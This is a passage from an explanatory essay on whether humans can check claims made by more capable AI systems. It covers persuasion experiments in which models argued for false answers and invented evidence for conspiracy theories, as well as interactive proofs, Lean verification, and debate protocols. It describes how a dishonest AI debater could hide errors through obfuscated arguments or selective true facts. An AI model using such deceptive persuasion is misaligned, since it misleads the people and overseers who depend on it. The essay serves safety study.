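| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2 per cent right. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised scores more than a human partner did when it argued for the truth, and lowered them more when it argued against it. The second finding supports the pessimist. But people still chose the right answer more often than not when Claude argued for the wrong one, so "usually convinces" would be an exaggeration here.

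Claude's honest arguments raised accuracy by 12 points and its dishonest ones lowered it by 15, but accuracy had much more room to fall. Out of a hundred answers, someone working alone would get about 30 wrong, and Claude's honest arguments corrected 12 of those, or two in five. Its dishonest arguments spoiled 15 of the 70 or so right answers, or about one in five. By this measure, Claude was roughly twice as effective when it argued for the right answer. In this quiz, *t*, the previous section's term for the help an arguer gets from being right, seems to have been well above zero.

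Another possible explanation is that people who give wrong answers may be guessing, and guessers are easy to persuade either way. If so, Claude's honest arguments did better mainly because they met less resistance, rather than because they were true. We can't tell from the averages whether this is the case, and the calculation also leaves out anyone who moved away from the answer Claude recommended.

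Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on. At the first question, people followed its advice about 13 points more often than they followed a person's, and this lead shrank by about a point with each further question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues also looked at quiz takers who stayed at least 80 per cent confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Afterwards, these people followed Claude's advice 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. Human partners did not lose influence in this way.

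People who caught the machine saying something false began to discount what it told them, which is somewhat encouraging for the owner, but they could catch it only if they already knew the answer. An owner who has fixed boilers for thirty years might catch the robot in a mistake about the boiler and then be more careful about what it says about the pension. If the robot was honest about everything except the keys, the owner would get no such warning.

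Liu and colleagues also asked what made Claude persuasive. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the human partners wrote 14, and it used more words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely". Their analysis suggested that the certainty helped. That would fit Donovan's reaction to QT-1, which sounded so sure that he wondered whether it was right. But when Hackenburg and colleagues checked for the same effect, their models used fewer such words than the human persuaders and were still more persuasive. Sounding certain may help some models in some settings, but it isn't necessary.

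In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and compared it with the human partners from the first experiment. DeepSeek was not significantly more persuasive overall, but it was better at misleading people. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 34.7 per cent of the time when DeepSeek recommended it, and 28.2 per cent when a person did.

### Towards and away from conspiracy theories

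The participants in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) had much less knowledge to fall back on than the quiz takers did. Each of the 3,996 Americans in the four experiments named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a language model instructed to argue either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false.

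The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. When it argued for a theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on average, and when it argued against one, belief fell by 12.1. With the ordinary version, belief rose by 11.9 points or fell by 12.9. The rise and fall did not differ in size by a statistically significant amount for either version, so arguing for the truth gave the model no detectable advantage on average.

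One participant started 49 per cent confident that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and made up evidence for it. By the end, the participant was 99 per cent confident and writing that people needed to stand up to those in power. In a second conversation, the model corrected the false claims, which lowered the participant's confidence to 10 per cent.

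Gorgias's concession may explain why the truth seemed to help in the quiz but not here. Quiz takers who worked alone already got 70 per cent of the answers right. These participants had picked subjects on which they were undecided, and had less knowledge to test the model's claims against. This is only a guess, because the experiments also used different models and very different questions. If it is right, the robot's skill should matter most when the owner knows little about the subject and relies on the robot for information.

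The truth did have some advantages that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for one. After a second conversation in which the model rebutted its own false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended up below where it had started. Part of that fall might be because people move towards whoever spoke last. Only people who had heard the case for a theory got a correction, so the experiment couldn't show whether a false second conversation would undo a true one just as easily.

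Costello and colleagues then told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate information. It remained about as good at talking people out of conspiracy theories, reducing belief by 11 points, but when told to promote them it now raised belief by only 4.6 points. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it barely argued for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it while setting out the facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, it had only 64 per cent of its former effect.

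It was still able to mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. The robot could do the same with the pension by giving true figures for the fund's three best years and leaving out the other seven, and every sentence would pass a fact-check.

The last experiment used newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theories by 23, 21 and 16 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused and argued against the theories instead, and people who were supposed to hear the case for a theory ended up believing it 14 points less. A very capable model is therefore not necessarily as capable at promoting falsehoods. But this protection comes from the people who build and train the model, and listeners may be unable to tell whether it is there.

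### From a change of mind to a decision

An average shift of 12 or 14 points is large for a single conversation, but it doesn't amount to convincing people in the ordinary sense. Suppose the owner is 80 per cent confident that they should keep the keys, and that the robot's argument costs them 14 points. They are now at 66 and will probably keep them. An owner who started at 55 would drop to 41 and might hand them over. So premise 2 is too strong for an owner with a firm opinion and some knowledge behind it, and much closer to the truth for one who was undecided. (Averages hide a good deal, as the person who went from 49 to 99 shows.)

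People may also be slower to act on a new belief than to adopt it. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it from Claude or Grok raised that share by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant, although both models had moved beliefs by more than 20 points. Voters may be less cautious. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) quotes David Rand, who worked on several of these studies, saying that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched their voting intention after a conversation with a partisan chatbot. In the United States it was one in 25. Like the sharing results, these figures measure stated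 intentions rather than actions.

Most of the effect also wears off. In September 2026, 2,782 of the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' first three experiments rated the policies again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

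It is hard to say how much of this carries over to a household. The participants were paid volunteers who exchanged text with a stranger, usually about a subject somebody else had chosen. An owner would already know the robot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages from people we know can be unusually effective, and in Costello and colleagues' experiments, participants who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. However, frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, and an owner who talks to the robot every day would be a very frequent user. The robot could also raise the subject again every morning, but nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

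If the argument's persuasive effect faded over time, that would help an owner who heard the robot's case for holding the keys in March and didn't have to decide until September, but not one who handed over the keys the same night.

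## Checking a claim one could not have worked out

An owner who has until September to decide about the keys can spend the time checking what the robot told them in March. Premise 3 is that the owner cannot do this, though the carbon monoxide meter is already an exception. People can often check an answer they could not have found. The owner may therefore be able to check the robot's claims even if, as a pessimist could reply, the boiler is an easy case and a machine much smarter than its owner will mostly make claims the owner could never have worked out alone.

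### Finding and checking

Take the number 8,051. Someone who wants to find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it might try dividing it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first twenty-two primes all leave a remainder, and the twenty-third, 83, works. Someone who hears the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. (There is a shortcut, because 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). But the person who only has to check the answer doesn't need to spot it.)

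The gap in difficulty between finding two factors and checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. In 1874 the economist William Stanley Jevons asked his readers which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799, and thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know. Others found the answer, 89,681 and 96,079, within thirty years. Anyone with a calculator can confirm it in seconds without knowing how Jevons chose the numbers or whether he was honest.

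Computer scientists group questions like this into a class called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if, whenever the answer is yes, some piece of evidence would let a person or computer confirm it quickly. Quickly here means that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. One example is whether all the owner's furniture will fit into a van. There are so many ways to load a van that a plan that works may be very hard to find, but an owner who has one can follow it and check that everything fits.

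Most computer scientists believe that finding a solution is sometimes much harder than checking one, but nobody has proved it. This open problem is known as P versus NP. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in November 2026 that he felt for the first time that a proof might not be far off. The owner doesn't need that proof, because checking a loading plan is quick whether or not there is also a quick way to find one.

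If the robot claims instead that the furniture *won't* fit, the owner has a harder problem, because no single plan can show this. The owner might try a hundred arrangements without success but could still have missed one that works, and a list of every arrangement that fails would be far too long to read. The owner may do better to ask the robot questions than to ask it for evidence.

### Two balls and a coin

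Suppose the owner is colour-blind and has two balls that look identical to them. The robot claims that one is red and the other green. Nothing the robot says will let the owner see the difference, but they can still test the claim. They show the robot the balls, one in each hand, then go into the next room and toss a coin. If it lands heads, they swap the balls, and if tails, they don't. They come back, hold out the balls again and ask the robot whether they swapped them.

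If the colours differ, the robot can answer correctly every time. If the balls are exactly alike, the robot sees the same thing either way and can only guess, so it will be right half the time. Its chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

That figure is the chance that a guessing robot would pass, not the chance that a robot that passed was guessing. The second chance also depends on what the owner believed before the test. Suppose they began by thinking there was one chance in a thousand that the colours differed. After twenty correct answers, they should put the chance that the balls are the same colour at about one in a thousand. The robot has changed their mind almost completely without giving them an argument, and being good at arguing would not have helped it pass.

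The test works only if the result of each coin flip is secret. A robot that could watch the next room through a camera would pass even if the balls were identical. So would a robot that noticed its owner had stopped flipping the coin and was swapping the balls every other turn.

The claim also has to be precise. Twenty correct answers show only that the robot can tell the balls apart. It might do that by a scratch, so an owner who cares about the colour has to rule scratches out. If the robot had claimed that one ball was more beautiful than the other, it could have passed the same test, and the owner would have learned nothing about beauty.

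### How far questioning can go

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff gave a mathematical description of conversations like this one, which they called interactive proofs. László Babai published a similar idea in the same year. One party, the prover, may have unlimited computing power. The other, the verifier, has limited time and a supply of random numbers, and finishes by accepting or rejecting the claim. If the claim is true, a prover that follows the rules must get the verifier to accept it with a probability of at least 2/3. If the claim is false, no prover may get the verifier to accept it with a probability above 1/3. The verifier can make both kinds of mistake as rare as desired by repeating the conversation and taking the majority result.

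The limit on false claims applies to every possible prover, including one far cleverer than the person who designed the test. So the capability gap between the robot and its owner doesn't matter in an interactive proof, though it did in everything else the owner has tried.

In Babai's version, the prover sees each random number as soon as the verifier has drawn it. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that this makes surprisingly little difference. If a verifier can settle a question using secret coins, then there is also a conversation that settles it using open ones, though it may be more complicated. The verifier only has to make sure that the prover can't predict the coins. (The colour-blind owner still has to hide theirs, because that particular test fails without secrecy.)

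A few years later, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to check a total with far too many parts for the verifier to add up. Suppose the heating has two switches, *x* and *y*, each 0 when off and 1 when on, and that it costs 1 + 2x + y + 3xy pounds a day to run. The four settings cost £1, £2, £3 and £7, which add up to £13. The robot claims the total is £14.

The owner asks the robot for the total over both positions of *y*, with *x* left as an unknown. The correct answer is 3 + 7x. The owner can check that this fits the claimed total by putting in 0 and 1 for *x* and adding the results, which gives 3 + 10 = 13. A robot that has claimed 14 needs a different formula to pass this check, such as 3 + 8x. The owner then picks a random number for *x*, say 5, which works in the formulas even though no switch has a position 5. Two different straight lines cross at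 most once, so the robot's false formula will almost certainly give a false value at a random point, and the robot then has to defend that value in the same way.

| Stage | Honest robot | Robot that claimed 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Total over all four settings | 13 | 14 |
| Formula with *x* unknown | 3 + 7x | 3 + 8x |
| Its value at x = 5 | 38 | 43 |
| Formula with x = 5 and *y* unknown | 11 + 16y | 11 + 21y |
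| Its value at y = 2 | 43 | 53 |
| Owner's own calculation at x = 5, y = 2 | 43 | 43 |

The last line shows that the robot's total is false. With two switches, adding up the four costs would have been quicker. With fifty switches there are more than a thousand trillion settings, but the owner needs only fifty rounds of questions and one calculation at the end. If the owner chooses each random number from a million possibilities, and the formula is as simple in each switch as this one, a false total will go undetected at most about once in 20,000 attempts.

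In 1990 Adi Shamir built on this method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions that an interactive proof can settle, and PSPACE is the class that a computer can answer using a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes the question of whether the furniture fits in the van, so the robot could in principle prove that it doesn't. It also includes the question of who can force a win in many board games, if the rules limit how long a game can last. A powerful enough machine could convince a suspicious beginner that White has a forced win without teaching them anything about how to play.

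The machine would have to be very powerful, though, because the prover in Shamir's theorem has to carry out the full calculation. For a problem of realistic size, this could take longer than anyone can wait. A robot that only strongly suspected that White was winning, as a grandmaster might, would fail the test even if it was right. The theorem also applies only to claims that someone has already stated mathematically.

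### Proof assistants

Mathematicians have a more practical tool for long arguments, the proof assistant, which is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. One of the best known is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013. The user writes the definitions, the statement to prove and every step of the proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows by a fixed set of rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

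The kernel applies the same rules to a proof of ten lines and a proof of a million, no matter who wrote it or how persuasive they are. If the kernel passes the proof, the statement follows from the definitions and the axioms, which are the assumptions the proof starts from. Lean can list those axioms, so a user can see whether anyone has added an extra one. The kernel itself could contain a mistake, but it is small enough for specialists to inspect, and people can check the same proof with kernels that other programmers wrote. Anthropic did something like this in November 2026 with a proof in theoretical computer science. Root.cz reports that the proof passed three independently written checking systems, although there was no public record of a full check by mathematicians.

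A kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is the one that people had in mind. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Someone who typed this into Lean and forgot the word "positive" would have written something false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A machine could refute that statement in one line, and the kernel would correctly accept the refutation, but it would not apply to Fermat's theorem. Definitions can also make a formal statement differ from the intended one. Lean's main mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, which is convenient for people writing proofs but could surprise someone reading a statement for the first time.

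A person still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but not the proof, which is usually much longer.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's paid service. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The release put mathematicians in roughly the owner's position, because a machine had established hundreds of claims that they had not been able to establish themselves.

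OpenAI had warned that not all the results came with Lean proofs and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues," as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). Some did, and Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how a single sign error, a plus for a minus or the reverse, invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three the day after releasing them and revised fourteen more. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

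About 42 per cent of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This should be fairly easy for some results. One manuscript takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function has no zero with a real part above 7/8. These zeros, the points where the function equals zero, govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The formal statement takes only nine lines, which a specialist can read in an afternoon. It uses the standard library's own definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging. Someone outside OpenAI has already rerun the Lean check.

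More than half of the results offer no such shortcut, so people have to read the proofs. Even if a specialist could check one family of results in a week, the 216 or so families without a Lean proof would take that person more than four years. Many specialists can share the work, but only if they are willing to do it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, an expert on Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts close to his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

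People had done better at checking when there was only one proof. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved a geometry problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The company sent the proof privately to mathematicians, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes the 19-page companion paper that resulted, signed by nine researchers.

The share of results with a Lean proof doesn't seem to have grown much since October, as Infobae still put it at 42 per cent on 29 November. In the same article, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says he expects most of the results to turn out to be correct or fixable, and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. That is probably the fairest summary of the unformalised results for now.

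Mathematicians have learned more about what Lean can and can't settle from two other results that OpenAI announced that autumn. In September the company published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two different proofs. In that case the result stands, but people who read the paper to learn why it is true are relying on an argument that the kernel never checked.

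The other result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. In October OpenAI announced a proof that the theory is mathematically sound, which is one part of another famous problem. Five outside physicists examined the proof and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that they checked that the Lean formalisation, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects that the assessments mainly compare the Lean code with OpenAI's claims, and he denies that the result solves half of the original problem. Both sides could accept that the kernel made no mistake, but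 they disagree about whether the theorem it checked is the one that people wanted.

### "Simon says"

The physicists accepted a result whose proof they didn't fully understand. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a result accepted in this way can count as mathematical knowledge. The four-colour theorem is the claim that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof in 1976. They showed that the theorem was true if more than 1,400 arrangements of regions all had a certain property. A computer then spent over a thousand hours confirming that they did, a check no person could have done by hand.

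Thomas Tymoczko argued in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a competent person can go through it from beginning to end and see that it works. Nobody had surveyed the whole of this one. Mathematicians believed it partly because they believed that the computer had worked properly, and that belief rested on engineering and physics.

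Tymoczko imagined a community of mathematicians on Mars. A genius called Simon appears among them and proves many new results, with proofs the others can check. He then begins to announce results whose proofs he says he has verified himself but cannot write out because they are too long. The others have come to trust him, and before long "Simon says" is an accepted step in a Martian proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form. We may have better reasons to trust the computer than the Martians have to trust Simon, but in both cases a reader accepts a step because of where it came from.

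Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof *is* with how people find out that they have one. Surveying is one way to check a proof, and a computer gives mathematicians another, much as a telescope gives astronomers another way to look. In the same year, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the four-colour theorem rests on evidence about a machine but denied that this was new. Anyone who does a long sum on paper relies on their own memory and attention, and nobody can prove by logic alone that these worked properly. Even a short traditional proof depends on some evidence of this sort.

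Detlefsen and Luker seem to be right that the difference is one of degree, but the degree matters a great deal to the owner. The Martians can only accept or reject what Simon tells them. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem, including the part Appel and Haken had done by computer, in a proof assistant then called Coq. Anyone who doubts the proof can check it again on their own machine, and can read Coq's kernel if they doubt that too. They still have to rely on physics and engineering, but not on Appel, Haken or their computer.

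The owner loses this advantage if the robot runs the check. "Lean passed my proof" is only another claim by the robot, and accepting it is no different from accepting "Simon says". A robot that reads the post and keeps the accounts may well look after the household's computers too, so the owner might need a friend's laptop. (Whether Simon's earlier successes gave the Martians good reason to believe him is a question about track records, which comes up again in "When to believe a speaker one cannot check".)

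### What the tools can do for the owner

The owner can check whether the boiler leaks by reading the meter, without any of these methods, even though an engineer might need all day to find out why it leaks.

The owner can check part of the claim about the pension. Suppose the robot points out that the owner's present fund charges 1.2 per cent a year and the new one 0.2 per cent. If both grow by 5 per cent a year before charges, £100,000 will become about £211,000 in the present fund after twenty years and about £255,000 in the new one. The owner can look up the charges and confirm the arithmetic with a spreadsheet. But the 5 per cent is a forecast, and so is the assumption that it will be the same for both funds. A proof assistant could show that the conclusion follows if these forecasts are right, but checking the steps would not make the forecasts more likely to come true.

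Checking a random sample of the 300 pages works poorly if only a few contain mistakes. If thirty pages contain serious mistakes, an owner who checks ten at random has about two chances in three of finding at least one of them. If the whole case depends on a mistake on one page, the chance falls to one in thirty. The PCP theorem of 1992 solves this problem for formal proofs. One can rewrite any such proof so that a false claim produces errors throughout, and a reader who checks a few random places will probably find one. Nobody knows how to do the same for prose about financial markets. The owner could ask another machine to look for the bad page, which is part of the idea behind "Letting a second machine argue the other side".

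A proof assistant could show the owner what the robot's argument for the gift assumes. The robot might argue that people ought to prevent great suffering when they can do so without giving up anything of comparable importance, and that half the owner's savings would prevent great suffering at no such cost. If the robot had to write this out formally, the owner would get a list of its assumptions and could be sure the list was complete. QT-1's proof that the engineers did not make it could have passed Lean's check, but its false principle about superior beings would have appeared among the axioms, where Donovan could have pointed to it. The owner would still have to decide whether to accept the moral assumption, and questioning the robot wouldn't settle that. A robot that always gave the same verdict on which of two acts was better would be like the robot that could always pick out the more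 beautiful ball.

The robot's claim that the household would go better if it had the keys is both a forecast and a value judgement, and the owner might not agree with it about what counts as better. The ball test was so powerful because a wrong answer did no harm. The owner could play twenty rounds, catch the robot in a mistake in the seventh and still have both balls, but they may get only one round with the keys. They could lend the robot the keys for a weekend while a friend kept the power to cancel the arrangement. That would give them some evidence of how the robot behaves when someone can still stop it, but they need to know what it would do when nobody can.

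## Letting a second machine argue the other side

An owner who can't find the bad page in the pension analysis could ask a second machine to look for it. To give that machine a reason to look hard and report what it finds, the owner might reward it for proving the robot wrong. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this idea into a game. Two equally able machines see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a judge who knows less than either of them decides which one said more that was true and useful. That machine wins and the other loses. The cases that matter are those where the machines disagree, since there is little to argue about if both give the same answer.

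"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two machines advising a judge on where to go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might choose wrongly by stopping at any of several points, so the debate continues until one machine has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. A machine that switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through should lose, because Bali was enough to beat its original answer.

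Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train machines. A machine would play many debates against a copy of itself and learn to do whatever wins. If honesty wins, the machine should become honest, and its owner wouldn't then need a debate about every question. But an owner could also hold a debate about a single question, such as the pension.

Either use depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The chess formula can illustrate this. The robot now faces an equal, so the capability gap *d* is zero, and only *t*, the value of being right, separates the two sides. An honest debater can expect a score of 0.76 if *t* is 200 points, but only 0.5 if *t* is zero. If lies are easier to defend than to expose, *t* is negative and the honest side usually loses. Irving and colleagues say that whether their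 claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question, so, like premise 2, it needs to be tested.

### One path through the pension analysis

Suppose the robot's case for the new fund depends on ten sub-claims, all of which must be true. Each of these depends on ten more, and so on for five levels. The bottom level has 100,000 claims, each simple enough for the owner to check, such as that the fund's website gives the charge as 0.2 per cent. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take more than eight years of full-time work.

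In a debate, the robot lists its first ten sub-claims and the opponent picks the one it thinks is weakest. The robot supports that one with ten more, and the opponent picks again. After five choices they reach a single end point, which the owner checks. If it is false the robot loses, and if it is true the opponent does. The owner has seen fifty sub-claims and investigated one. (They have also had to judge, five times, whether the ten sub-claims would really establish the claim above them.)

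One true end point is normally weak evidence about the other 99,999, but here it is stronger evidence because the opponent was playing to win and could have steered the argument to any of them. If it had found a false end point, it would have gone there.

The rule that one flaw is enough also makes it risky to overwhelm the owner with facts. Competitive debaters lose marks when they leave an opponent's points unanswered, which rewards speakers for making many points. In this game, every extra claim that the conclusion depends on gives the opponent another chance to find a flaw.

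### What perfect players could settle

A judge who checks evidence from a single machine can settle questions in NP. When a second machine can object, the question becomes whether the first machine has a case that survives every objection. If the first machine can then reply, the question becomes whether it has a case such that, for every objection, it has a good reply. A forced win in chess has the same pattern, since White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has another move, and so on. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of turns can grow up to some fixed power of the question's length, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE.

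Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose the robot claims there are 78,499. The opponent asks how many lie below 500,000 and how many above. The robot's two answers have to add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent says which. The robot then splits that half the same way. After about twenty rounds only one number is left, so the judge only has to check the robot's addition and test whether that number is prime.

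The interactive proofs in the last section also reached PSPACE, and needed only one machine, but they work only for claims stated mathematically. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the main theorems about interactive proofs fail once the calculation includes answers from a black box, whose answers people can see but whose workings they can't. An owner's opinion about whether a forecast is reasonable is one such answer. Two competing machines can still help a judge check a calculation that depends on such opinions.

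The PSPACE result assumes optimal play, in which each machine always makes the best possible move, however much calculation that takes. In the prime-counting debate, for example, the opponent has to know the correct count for every range the robot mentions. The proof also uses a judge designed for the problem, who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real machines to achieve all of PSPACE. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's summary for general readers, adds that training isn't guaranteed to produce optimal play.

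### A mistake that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a way of lying that an opponent with limited computing power may be unable to expose. The liar makes what the paper calls an obfuscated argument, a long argument with an error at a step nobody can identify.

Suppose the robot's case has 10,000 independent steps, each 99.99 per cent likely to be true, and fails if any step is false. The chance that every step is true is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37 per cent. The case is more likely than not to contain a mistake, yet no step looks weak. The opponent has to attack one step, and whichever it picks is almost certainly true. The owner checks that step, finds nothing wrong, and declares the robot the winner.

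The owner could distrust all long arguments, but some honest ones are just as long. When a long argument is unsound, an honest opponent can only say that there is surely a mistake in it somewhere. A dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument, so the two debates look much the same to the owner.

A fast machine could check 10,000 short steps and find the false one, but it may fail when the steps stand for more work than either machine can do. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. A quick test proves that it has smaller factors without revealing what they are. A liar denying this can pick some number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to be able to factor the number to say reliably which one. The liar can keep dividing the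 range into smaller pieces without making it any easier for the opponent to choose between them.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would cause real trouble, because the opponent could explain that finding factors is much harder than running the test. They worried more about physics problems, for which they could build obfuscated arguments that they couldn't tell apart from honest ones. To build one, a debater finds a related sub-claim that would probably be true if their answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the process many times, without needing to know which sub-claims are false.

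An honest expert may struggle to reply even when they are sure of the answer. A doctor can be rightly confident of a diagnosis because of thousands of earlier patients, but an argument that justified it to a layperson would be far longer than the doctor's own reasoning and might look nothing like it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the similar point that a machine may be able to check a short version of an argument but be unable to write out the version a person could check, because it is too long.

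Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate between machines with limited computing power can establish much less than they had hoped. In their analogy, the set of problems debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to MA, a class like NP except that the checker may toss coins and occasionally make a mistake. Roughly, the owner could trust only conclusions that a computer as powerful as the debaters could check from a written proof.

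### Changing the rules

One reply is to make the robot write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023. The opponent reads all of it and points to a bad step. The owner then judges a fixed number of steps, no matter how long the argument is. Their example is a contract, in which a single misplaced comma can cost millions. They call this method doubly-efficient debate because both the judge's work and the honest machine's work stay manageable, even if the dishonest machine has unlimited computing power. The method also allows for an owner who might judge the same step differently on different days.

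This protocol assumes that a complete argument of this kind exists and that the robot can produce it. For the pension, the robot would have to produce all 100,000 end points, which a fast machine could probably do. With twenty levels instead of five, there would be 10²⁰ end points, and an opponent that checked a million every second would need about three million years to check them all.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the branching tree but stopped asking the opponent to find the flaw. The robot, now called the prover, lists its sub-claims. The opponent, now called the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. The robot then has to pick a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low, earning points in proportion to the error.

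Suppose one of the ten sub-claims is false and neither machine knows which. The opponent can give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The robot will usually pick a true one, so it gains only from an error of ten percentage points in the opponent's estimate. If it hides the flaw again at the next level, the error shrinks to one percentage point. The robot's score also falls because the opponent rated the main claim as unlikely at the start. An obfuscated argument doesn't help the robot here, because it works only if the robot can't find the flaw either.

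To win, an honest robot must be able to answer every sub-claim it relies on, and its argument must be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most an ε chance of changing. A claim that needs all ten of its sub-claims has a ρ of 10. If a claim needs the support of a majority of a large number of studies, and two-thirds support it, ρ is only 4. If an argument needs all of its 10,000 steps, ρ is 10,000, so a 0.01 per cent chance of error in each step is enough to put the conclusion in doubt.

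The protocol rejects some true claims because the robot has no stable way to argue for them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake, since unstable arguments for true and false claims look the same. That seems right for the keys, but an owner would also lose something by rejecting good advice about the pension because it rested on a long calculation.

The protocol has other costs. Its guarantee against lies holds on average over many questions, and not for each one. The opponent may also need far more computing power than the robot, because the proven limit on its work contains a factor of 2 to the power of three times the number of sub-claims. With ten sub-claims, that factor is about a billion. (The first version of the proof contained an error in how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed it, so the mistake was at least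 one that somebody could find.)

### How many questions the owner must answer

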